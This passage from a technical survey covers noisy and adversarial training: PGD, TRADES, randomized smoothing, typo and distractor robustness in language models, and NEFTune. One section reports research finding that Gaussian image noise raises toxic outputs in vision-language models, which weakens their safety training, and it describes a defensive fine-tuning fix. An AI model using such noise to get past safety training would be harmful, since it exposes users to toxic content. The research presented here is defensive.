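As with random noise, a small share of perturbed images provided most of the benefit, and removing all clean images only reduced accuracy on clean images. The attack strength ε also had to vary during training, because a network trained at a single ε became robust only to that value.

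This protection did not extend to stronger attacks. When the attack took many small steps towards the least likely class, accuracy was 1.5% with adversarial training and 0.7% without it.

Single-step training can also produce misleading test results. The fast gradient sign method uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. One network trained this way classified 87.0% of attacked images correctly but only 76.6% of clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking and avoided it by perturbing images toward the least likely class, which does not require the true label.

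### Dropping the clean part

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained on multi-step attacks and left out the clean loss. Their loss for each example is

max J(x + δ), over all δ that change no value by more than ε

This corresponds to λ = 0, but clean images still influence training indirectly. The worst-case loss can never be lower than the clean loss, because δ = 0 is one of the allowed changes. Training that reduces the worst-case loss therefore also lowers an upper bound on the clean loss. The average loss under random noise is not such a bound, because it can be lower than the clean loss.

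Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. On CIFAR-10 they allowed changes of 8 grey levels and used seven steps per training batch, so each update needed eight gradient computations instead of one. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting network in percent:

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 87.3 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1 |
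| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8 |

A network of the same design reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training. Worst-case training also needs a larger network. Small networks that could learn to classify handwritten digits with ordinary training predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD.

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on true robustness, since a better attack might find more errors. To check PGD, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were similar, which suggests that gradient-based attacks would not easily find much worse changes but doesn't prove that none exist.

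### What TRADES changes

TRADES, a method from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, brings the clean loss back and removes the label from the worst-case part. In the notation used for stability training, its loss is

L = J(x) + α max D(f(x), f(x′))

where x′ ranges over all allowed changes to x. The second term is a consistency loss, as in stability training, but it uses the worst-case copy instead of a random one.

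The method follows from splitting the error under attack into the ordinary error on clean inputs and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that an attacker can push across a nearby decision boundary. The label loss reduces the ordinary error and the consistency loss reduces the boundary error, so α sets the balance between accuracy and robustness.

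Zhang and colleagues use a simple example to show that accuracy on clean inputs and robustness to attack can conflict. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates between successive intervals of width ε. A perfect classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker who can move inputs by ε can make it fail on all of them. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The example is extreme because the attacker's change can alter the correct answer, which a small change to a photograph rarely does.

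TRADES reached about 57% accuracy under attack, compared with at most about 47% for a set of earlier defences in the same setting. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, makes such measurements less certain. It reports that TRADES can mask gradients under some settings, so that the gradients guide an attack poorly and the network appears more robust than it is.

### Randomized smoothing

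Randomized smoothing uses random noise to give a guarantee against worst-case changes. The version by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, has four steps:

1. Train a base network on images with Gaussian noise of level σ.
2. Make many noisy copies of the input, with the same σ, and classify each one.
3. Return the class with the most votes.
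4. Use the winner's share of the votes to calculate a radius within which no change to the input can alter the result.

To derive the radius for two classes, A and B, suppose the base network classifies a noisy copy of x as A with probability p > ½. An attacker adds δ to x, so the noisy copies are centered on x + δ instead. The guarantee has to hold for every network that gives A a probability of p around x, including the one whose probability of A drops the most after this shift.

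The shift makes some noisy images more likely and others less likely, and this depends only on their position along the direction of δ. The most vulnerable network answers A on exactly those images whose likelihood falls the most, which lie on the side away from δ. Its boundary is therefore flat and perpendicular to δ. Since A has probability p before the attack, the boundary is at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The attack brings the centre of the noise closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, and the probability of A becomes

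Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This stays above ½, so A keeps its majority, as long as

‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. The radius falls to 0.64 at p = 0.9 and to 0.13 at p = 0.6. For comparison, changing a single value in an image from black to white is a perturbation of length 1.

Ford and colleagues used the same formula for a flat boundary, but here it holds for every network because the flat boundary is the worst case. With more than two classes, it remains valid if p is the winning class's probability and all the other classes are grouped as B. The guarantee covers the majority vote, not the base network's answer to a single image, and it does not establish that the winning class is correct.

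### Accuracy and noise level

The true p is unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound for it from 100,000 noisy copies, with at most a 0.1% chance that the resulting radius is too large. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, this procedure cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that the smoothed classifier got right with a certified radius of at least the given size:

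| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 22 | 14 |

Certified accuracy at radius 0 is the accuracy without an attack. A larger σ allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image, so accuracy falls. On ImageNet, a smoothed ResNet-50 with σ = 0.25 had 67% accuracy and classified 49% of images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy was 44%, and 12% of images were classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 3.

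Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Prediction alone took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies and was correct for 65% of images, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% because the vote was too close.

### Why the base network needs noise

The radius formula holds for any base network, but it is useful only if the network classifies noisy images well. A network trained only on clean images usually does not, so the wrong class would often get a majority, or the right class's majority would be too small for a useful radius. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) still gives this weakness as the reason smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly without special training.

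Cohen and colleagues trained only on noisy images, which is the mixed loss with λ = 0. This fits the view of λ as a guess about deployment, because the base network receives only noisy inputs in use. Training at a different noise level from the one used for voting lowered certified accuracy, and too little training noise seemed to lower it more than too much.

The ordinary label loss suits this purpose well. If q is the probability that the network gives the correct class on a noisy copy, then

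E[−ln q] ≥ −ln E[q]

The left side is the training loss, so a low loss ensures a high average probability E[q]. E[q] is roughly the share of votes for the correct class, so a high E[q] usually means a large majority for that class.

### Noise shaped by a network's activations

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, asked whether noise at an inner layer works better when it resembles the disturbance an attack causes there. They started with a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains grey images of clothing. They fed it clean and attacked versions of the training images and recorded how the values at one inner layer differed between the two. They then computed the covariance of these differences, which describes how much each one varies and which ones vary together.

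They then added Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer and retrained the later layers on clean images. The noise stayed on during testing. They compared this with noise that matched only each value's variance and with noise that had the same variance everywhere. All three types of noise had the same average variance.

The table shows accuracy in percent when attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the Square attack uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients:

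| Attack | Full covariance | Separate variances | Equal variance | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 33 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| PGD | 35 | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| One gradient step | 50 | 39 | 35 | 16 |
| Square | 75 | 71 | 59 | 6 |

The covariance made a large difference against the strongest attacks. Noise modelled on the network's response to ordinary Gaussian noise worked about as well as noise modelled on an attack. Against AutoPGD with changes of up to 0.04, accuracy was 69% with the Gaussian-based noise and 72% with the AutoPGD-based noise. With changes of up to 0.18, it was 33% and 25%, respectively.

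The advantage of full-covariance noise depended on the layer. The table shows results for noise at the second convolutional layer. At the first, noise with a separate variance for each value did better than full-covariance noise against AutoPGD at a strength of 0.10, with 56% accuracy compared with 49%. Stronger noise reduced clean accuracy.

Adversarial training still did better, with 74% accuracy against PGD at a strength of 0.10, compared with 57% for shaped noise. The true gap may be larger, because random noise also makes the gradients that guide an attack unreliable. An attacker can compensate by averaging the gradient over many draws of the noise, but Preble and colleagues do not report such a test.

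### Testing and certification in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now measure resistance to known attacks mainly with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. According to *Auto-ART*, AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 defended models and found many whose reported robustness was more than 10 points too high. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool behind RobustBench, the reference benchmark. The early PGD results above predate AutoAttack, so comparing them with current results requires care.

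Work on certification has tried to reduce the computation it requires and its dependence on a single noise level. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict a conservative lower bound on the winning class's probability. One pass through that network replaces thousands of noisy evaluations, with almost the same certified accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets σ vary between inputs. This is difficult because the proof assumes the same noise around x and x + δ, so an attacker must not be able to change σ.

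Certificates have also guaranteed much less robustness than attack tests suggest. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Mądry and colleagues, an attacker could change each of 3,072 values by up to 8 grey levels. The total length of the perturbation could then reach 1.74, so a smoothing certificate would need at least that radius to cover every such attack. The smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues certified at most 14% of images at a radius of 1.5, while the adversarially trained network withstood PGD on 45.8%. The gap includes both errors that PGD did not find and robustness that the certificate could not prove.

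## Noisy training for text and language models

A letter can't change slightly, as a pixel can, so noisy training for text either edits the text, with typos, swapped letters or missing words, or adds random numbers to the embeddings that represent its tokens (words or pieces of words). The smoothing theory for weak noise can apply to embeddings because they vary continuously, but it does not apply to edits.

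Edits can also change the correct answer. Deleting "not" from a film review may reverse its meaning, so that its original label is wrong. Even a typo that leaves the meaning intact can greatly change a language model's input. A common word is often a single token, but its misspelling may split into several rare ones with quite different embeddings.

### Typos in machine translation

Belinkov and Bisk (2017) ran an early test of edits as training noise in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. They translated talks from French, German and Czech into English and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The synthetic noise swapped two neighbouring letters inside a word, shuffled a word's middle letters, scrambled the whole word, or replaced one letter in each word with the letter on a neighbouring key.

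The natural errors were misspellings collected from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing. Every word that had a misspelling in the collection was replaced with one, which changed about 40% of the French words.

The main network built its representation of each word from the letters. Belinkov and Bisk trained it on noisy text only, so λ was 0, and they generated the noise once instead of drawing it afresh. The table shows BLEU scores for French:

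| Training text | Clean | Swapped | Scrambled | Keyboard | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swapped | 39.0 | 42.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Scrambled | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Scrambled and keyboard | 39.2 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
| Scrambled, keyboard and natural | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

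Training on one kind of error restored most of the quality lost to that kind. Training on scrambled words also protected against swapped letters, but training on swapped letters did not protect against scrambled words. Training on scrambled words, keyboard typos or natural errors gave almost no protection against the other two. Training on a mixture of all three gave the best average score but lowered the score on clean text by 5.6 points.

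Networks trained on synthetic errors still translated clean text fairly well, but the one trained on natural errors lost almost 14 points. This is probably because the replacement rule misspelled every word that had a listed misspelling, so the correct spelling never appeared in training. Keyboard typos changed different letters at random, which encouraged the network to recognise a word from whichever letters were intact.

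None of the types of synthetic noise helped much with natural errors. In a sample of about 40 German errors, 34% were phonetic and 32% were missing letters, and the synthetic noise included neither. Training on natural errors did help, but the training and test errors came from the same collection, so part of the gain may have come from learning particular misspellings.

*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion on the same translation benchmark. A network trained with synthetic noise only handled text with many natural misspellings better than a network trained on clean text. Training on synthetic typos can therefore improve robustness to real ones, although the first study shows that it does not always do so.

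Belinkov and Bisk also tried two methods that did not use noisy training. A network that averaged the embeddings of a word's letters ignored their order, so it scored 34.3 on both clean and scrambled French, but only 4.3 on keyboard typos. Spell checking raised Google Translate's score on French text with natural errors from 16.7 to 21.4, still far below its 43.3 on clean text.

### Fine-tuning on perturbed prompts

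Developers usually turn a general language model into an assistant by instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good answers. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, perturbed 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of about 123,000 instructions and left the answers unchanged. They misspelled, deleted, shuffled, replaced or inserted words, usually affecting a quarter of the words in an instruction.

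They tuned four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. When every test instruction was perturbed, the models tuned only on noisy instructions scored 0.1 to 1.4 points higher than those tuned on clean ones. Llama-3.1-70B gained the most, rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. Noisy tuning also raised its accuracy on clean instructions slightly, from 78.1% to 78.6%. After noisy tuning, it still scored 5.8 points lower on perturbed instructions than on clean ones.

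These gains are far smaller than those from noisy training on images. One reason is that some edits remove necessary information that even a trained model cannot reliably infer from the rest of the prompt. In one test question, the perturbation changed "correct adjective order" to "following adjective order", and the tuned model answered wrongly.

The results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, are hard to interpret. One untuned model's accuracy was 79.9% with clean instructions, 12.5% with a quarter of them perturbed, and 42.7% with all of them perturbed. Accuracy should not rise with more noise, so the scoring may be flawed.

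*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer trade-off for models that write code. The researchers altered letters, words or whole sentences in task descriptions and fine-tuned models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Compared with fine-tuning on clean data, this training usually lowered the share of correct programs on clean prompts by about 1–3%. It also usually lowered relative degradation, the fraction of its clean score that a model loses under perturbation, by about 4–6%.

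Relative degradation can fall even if the model gets no better at perturbed prompts. Suppose a model solves 30% of clean tasks and 27% of perturbed ones, a relative degradation of 10%. If tuning lowers the clean score to 28% and leaves the perturbed score unchanged, degradation drops to 3.6%. The summary figures therefore do not show how much accuracy on perturbed prompts improved.

Noise in the inputs does much less harm than wrong labels in the training data. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared the two on sentiment classification. With typos in 40% of the training inputs, Qwen2-0.5B reached 94.2% accuracy, versus 94.4% after clean training. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell to 57.7%.

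Some training sets keep a clean and a perturbed version of each prompt, as in the paired form of noisy training. *Towards Self-Robust LLMs* (2026) describes one that stores both versions with the correct answer.

### Irrelevant documents

Many language systems search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Here the noise is an unhelpful document. Training with such documents can teach a model to ignore them.

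Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, trained models with different choices of document and tested them on four question-answering datasets. The table shows the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference:

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 34.8 |
| Best available document | 39.3 | 46.0 |
| Random retrieved document | 41.1 | 48.3 |
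| Document for another question | 39.8 | 45.9 |
| Penalty on uneven performance across documents | 46.7 | 46.9 |

Training with a document for another question worked about as well as training with the best document. Much of the gain over the untrained models may come from learning the expected answer format, particularly for Llama-2. The elaborate penalty helped Llama-2, but for Llama-3 it worked no better than training with random documents. Ding and colleagues conclude that the benefits of complex robust training "drop off dramatically" as models improve. Their average scores show a more modest change, with the gap between the best and worst of eight training methods shrinking from 11.1 to 7.8 points.

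As with images, noisy training protects mainly against the kind of noise used in training. *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) replaced some training documents with random ones. The resulting models were more robust to random documents, but not necessarily to longer lists of documents or poorer ranking.

Distracting text also lowers the scores of models trained to reason at length. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to eleven tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents and to 48.0 with misleading text written for each question.

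Lee and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a mixture of questions with and without distractors. With random documents in the test prompts, ordinary fine-tuning lowered its average score from 35.7 to 21.2, which they attribute to forgetting. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of imitating given ones, raised it to 38.1. Adding a reward for identifying the helpful information during reasoning raised it further. The paper reports this average as 55.5, but calculating it from the eleven individual scores in the same way as the other averages gives 44.6. With the other two kinds of distractor, the additional reward added only about 2 points.

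### NEFTune

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added noise to embeddings for a different purpose, to get better answers to ordinary prompts. If an example has L tokens and each embedding contains d numbers, NEFTune adds to every number

α u / √(Ld)

where u is a fresh random number, uniform between −1 and 1, and α sets the strength. Jain and colleagues tried α values of 5, 10 and 15.

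The scaling keeps the total length of the noise the same for every example. The average of u² is 1/3, so the expected squared length of all Ld noise values together is

Ld · α²/(Ld) · 1/3 = α²/3

and the length is about α/√3. A longer example spreads this over more tokens, so each token's share has a length of about α/√(3L). At α = 5, that is 0.41 for an example of 50 tokens and 0.13 for one of 512. With d = 4,096, as in LLaMA-2-7B, each number in the longer example gets noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.002.

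This noise is too weak to turn one word into another. In a sample of 5,200 training examples, every noisy embedding stayed closest to its original token at all three noise strengths.

NEFTune adds noise to every training example, so its loss has no clean term (λ = 0), and the tests use clean prompts. It is therefore closer to the "jitter" of the 1990s, which aimed at better generalisation, than to training for noise robustness.

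The main test was AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the answers of LLaMA-2-7B, in percent, after tuning on each of four datasets:

| Tuning data | Without noise | NEFTune |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.8 | 64.7 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.3 | 79.6 |
| ShareGPT | 68.7 | 76.3 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.0 | 70.6 |

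Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Jain and colleagues say they have no conclusive explanation, but suggest that noise keeps the model from copying the style and wording of a small tuning dataset. The NEFTune model reproduced fewer of the training answers word for word, and its loss was higher on the training data but slightly lower on another dataset. Random noise did better than FreeLB, an earlier method that adds worst-case noise to embeddings.

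Part of the gain may come from longer answers, which judges tend to prefer. With Alpaca data, the average answer grew from 375 to 1,062 characters. To test this, Jain and colleagues made the ordinary version of LLaMA-1 write more. Asking for long and comprehensive answers raised its score from 32.4% to 48.0%, and preventing it from stopping early raised the score to 38.6%. NEFTune reached 62.0%, so length does not seem to explain the whole gain, although forcing a model to continue may only add filler.

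GPT-4 also favoured NEFTune more often than people did, preferring its answers to those of a model trained without noise 92.8% of the time. The human judges, who were the paper's authors, preferred NEFTune's answers in 74.6% of comparisons, excluding draws. Jain and colleagues also chose α by its AlpacaEval score, with ChatGPT as the judge, which may have inflated the results.

Later results were mixed. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) combined NEFTune with training that also predicts the instruction, and found that the noise could raise AlpacaEval scores further. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), a later account of the same method, reports increases of up to 13.3 points. Both used the same kind of automatic judge as the original study. In *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (2024), NEFTune made almost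 no difference on a summarisation task. A small model's summaries won 27.2% of comparisons when it was trained with NEFTune and 27.0% when it was not, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points across three runs. The large gains may therefore be specific to open-ended conversation.

### Noisy images and toxic replies

Vision-language models take images as well as text, so developers can train them with ordinary pixel noise. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) found that such noise can weaken a model's safety training. They paired images with 1,200 text prompts that tend to draw toxic replies. Adding Gaussian noise at a level of 0.1 to the images raised the share of toxic replies in all three models they tested.

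They then fine-tuned the part of each model that processes images, using 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 general ones. Each training image had a 70% chance of receiving Gaussian noise, with a level drawn between 0.01 and 0.15. This is the split form of noisy training with a λ of 0.3. The table compares the result, Robust-VLGuard, with tuning on an earlier safety dataset, VLGuard. Helpfulness is the score on a general test of vision and language skills, and all values are percentages:

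| Model | Safety tuning | Toxic, clean image | Toxic, noisy image | Helpfulness, clean image | Helpfulness, noisy image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | None | 50.5 | 57.2 | 59.9 | 54.4 |
| InternVL2-8B | VLGuard | 27.7 | 39.9 | 42.9 | 42.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | Robust-VLGuard | 29.9 | 34.5 | 56.2 | 52.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | None | 57.7 | 60.1 | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | VLGuard | 50.3 | 52.3 | 28.8 | 29.8 |
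| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Robust-VLGuard | 43.6 | 42.3 | 30.3 | 29.8 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | None | 34.8 | 44.1 | 26.7 | 24.0 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | VLGuard | 41.3 | 43.7 | 17.5 | 17.6 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | Robust-VLGuard | 16.0 | 16.5 | 26.9 | 27.3 |

Most of the reduction in toxic replies also appears on clean images, so it probably comes from the safety examples rather than the noise. The noise's contribution should appear in the gap between clean and noisy images. This gap shrank from 9.3 points to 0.5 for MiniGPT-4 and from 6.7 to 4.6 for InternVL2. VLGuard tuning widened InternVL2's gap to 12.2 points, but the two kinds of tuning used different data as well as different noise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise. Two of the three models also became somewhat less helpful.

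Wang and colleagues also defend against deliberate attacks by first passing the image through a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. This makes the attacker's pattern more like Gaussian noise, which the tuned model can tolerate better.

Noise can also improve reasoning about clean images. *NoisyRollout* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning in which a model answers each question several times and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group average. Half of the answers came from a clean image and half from a noisy copy, and the noise was reduced during training. The updates changed each answer's probability given the clean image, even for answers that came from the noisy copy, so mistakes caused by misreading the noisy copy became less likely on the clean one.

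Training this way on 2,100 geometry problems raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests from 57.2% to 59.2%, compared with the same reinforcement learning on clean images. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 64.7% to 65.5%. The tests had no added noise, so the gains are in reasoning and perception, not noise robustness. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) keeps the even split but moves the noise from the image to the model's last inner layer.

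### Larger and newer models

Larger models still lose accuracy when prompts contain typos. In *Brittlebench* (2026), changes such as typos and altered spacing lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by about 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by about 9.3. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of 14.7 points in its reasoning mode, the largest drop for any commercial setting tested. The samples had only 100 questions, so this figure is imprecise.

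Larger models are more robust to typos in some tests but not in others. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found that larger models kept more of their accuracy as the number of typos grew. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), French keyboard typos lowered six models' scores by 0.9 to 4.0 points. Larger models within a family lost less under heavy perturbations, but their probability estimates were not correspondingly more robust. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear link between size and robustness to typos.

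Accuracy on clean text does not reliably predict how well a model handles typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting user requests by intent. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on clean text, but it lost almost nine times as much accuracy to typos as the newer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost 1.3 points.

Instruction tuning on mostly clean prompts does not make language models robust to typos. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), the scores of instruction-tuned Gemma models on maths problems fell from about 48 to 33 points when the typo rate reached 40%. Models trained on raw web text have presumably seen many misspellings, but nobody controlled their kind or number.

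These tests reveal a weakness but do not show whether noisy training would reduce it. In Alajrami and colleagues' experiments, even a 70-billion-parameter model gained only 1.4 points on noisy instructions. Noisy tuning still seems worth trying when the expected errors are known and the model can recover the meaning from the remaining text.

Another option is to detect noisy prompts and give them more computation. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) studies typing errors inside Korean syllables, which lowered one model's score by up to 10 points. A simple classifier could detect these errors from the model's internal representation, including kinds of error left out of the classifier's training. The paper's system has the model reason step by step only when the classifier detects a likely typo. This recovered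 much of the accuracy gain from step-by-step reasoning without slowing down most clean prompts.

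## Why clean accuracy falls, and when it does not

Noisy training lowers clean accuracy when it makes a network discard information that is useful in clean inputs but hidden by noise. This can have several causes, which require different remedies.

### An invented example with two features

Suppose that each input has two features and that the label is +1 or −1. Feature B always has the same sign as the label but is tiny, at ±0.1. Feature A is large, at ±3, but has the wrong sign 10% of the time. The noise is Gaussian with σ = 1. It flips the sign of B almost half the time and almost never flips A:

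| Feature used | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| B | 100% | 54% |
| A | 90% | 90% |

A model that can use only one feature gets more answers right with B if

λ + 0.540(1 − λ) > 0.900λ + 0.899(1 − λ)

which holds when λ is above about 0.78. Below that, the model should switch to A and lose 10 points of clean accuracy. Training on cross-entropy makes the switch more likely. To be confident about a clean B of 0.1, the model needs a large weight on B, which turns noise into confident mistakes. For a logistic model of one feature, B has the lower loss only when λ is above about 0.97.

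Combining the two features in a weighted sum hardly helps. The sum classifies every clean input correctly only if B's weight is more than 30 times A's, and its accuracy on noisy inputs is then at most about 57%.

A more flexible model loses no clean accuracy. In clean inputs the features are exactly ±3 and ±0.1, which almost never happens with noise. The model can check for these values, using B when it finds them and A otherwise, which gives 100% accuracy on clean inputs and 90% on noisy ones. Clean accuracy therefore falls when noise destroys a feature and the model also has too little capacity to use that feature only where it works.

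Too few examples can have the same effect. The flexible model learns to rely on B over A only from clean examples in which A is wrong. With ten clean examples, there is a 35% chance that A is right in all of them.

Batch normalisation can also lower clean accuracy, because it divides each inner value by its standard deviation in the batch. In a clean batch, B has a standard deviation of 0.1, so normalisation turns it into ±1. In a half-noisy batch, the standard deviation is 0.71, so a clean B becomes only ±0.14. Later layers can amplify B, but they also amplify the noise.

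### Features that an attacker can reverse

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a similar conflict for worst-case perturbations. In its example, one strong feature, equal to ±1, matches the label 95% of the time. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η = 3/√d in the direction of the label. With d = 10,000, η is only 0.03, so a single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

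An attacker who can change each value by 2η moves the mean of every weak feature from η to −η. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the other class. When they disagree with the strong feature, a classifier should follow the weak features if the input is clean and the strong one if it is attacked, and it cannot tell which is the case. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy under attack of at most

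pδ / (1 − p)

where p is 0.95 here. A clean accuracy of 99% allows at most 19% under attack, and 96% allows at most 76%. Neither more data nor a larger network can change this.

Random noise creates no such conflict in this example. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.06, the size of the attack on each value, barely affects the average of the weak features. Even at σ = 1, the average is right 98% of the time, compared with only 81% for the strong feature, so a classifier trained on noise should keep using the weak features. Random noise destroys a weak signal more easily when the signal, like B, sits in a single value and the network cannot average it with others.

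Tsipras and colleagues also tested the idea on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten fives from sevens. They used standard training, but only on the pixels that correlate best with the label. As they added less correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. With few pixels, the classifier was more robust than an adversarially trained one.

For deep networks, how much clean accuracy falls depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 8 grey levels, clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 79.6% when all training images were attacked and to 84.7% when half were. Leaving half the images clean also lowered accuracy under attack from 41.9% to 37.6%. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, leaving half the images clean raised clean accuracy from 97.4% to 99.2% and lowered accuracy under attack by only 0.4 points.

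Researchers dispute whether the theoretical example describes real images. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the example's attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. The paper's version has one weak feature, with η = 3, and a strong feature that is right 90% of the time. If the strong feature is already wrong and the attacker moves the weak feature from 3 to −3, the opposite label becomes about 600 million times as likely as the original one, so the attack has arguably changed the correct label.

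*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" because the classes in image datasets are separated, which would mean that training methods cause it. But this argument concerns small changes to an image, and random noise with σ = 0.5 hides most of the image's detail.

### Correct labels that mislead

Extra training examples can raise clean error even when their labels are correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this for linear regression with more weights than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data exactly, and the solution used is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

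Suppose the output equals x₁, so the true weights on x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0. If the training data contain no information about either input, the method sets both weights to 0. Now add a correct example with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and an output of 1. The method then chooses the smallest weights that fit it, which are ½ and ½. The first weight improves, but the second, which was right, becomes wrong. If x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance v in ordinary inputs, the expected squared error changes from 1 to (1 + v)/4, so it rises if v is greater than 3.

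Randomly altered copies could do the same harm, because the argument does not depend on an attacker choosing the extra example. Enough varied data would remove the harm by determining every weight. However, the theory assumes that altering an input does not change how likely each label is, and strong noise violates this by removing evidence about the label.

The effect of more data is less clear in experiments. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by less as the labelled training set grew. On handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were scarce and reduced it when they were plentiful. A theory by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, may reconcile these results: under weak attacks, the drop in clean accuracy first grows with the amount of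 data and then disappears.

As a remedy, Raghunathan and colleagues examined robust self-training. It first trains an ordinary network on the labelled data and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled images. A second network then trains on clean and attacked versions of both sets. In linear regression, they prove that a version of this method never has a higher clean error than standard training. On CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 unlabelled images and attacks of up to 8 grey levels. The table shows accuracy in percent:

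| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Standard | Yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial | Yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |

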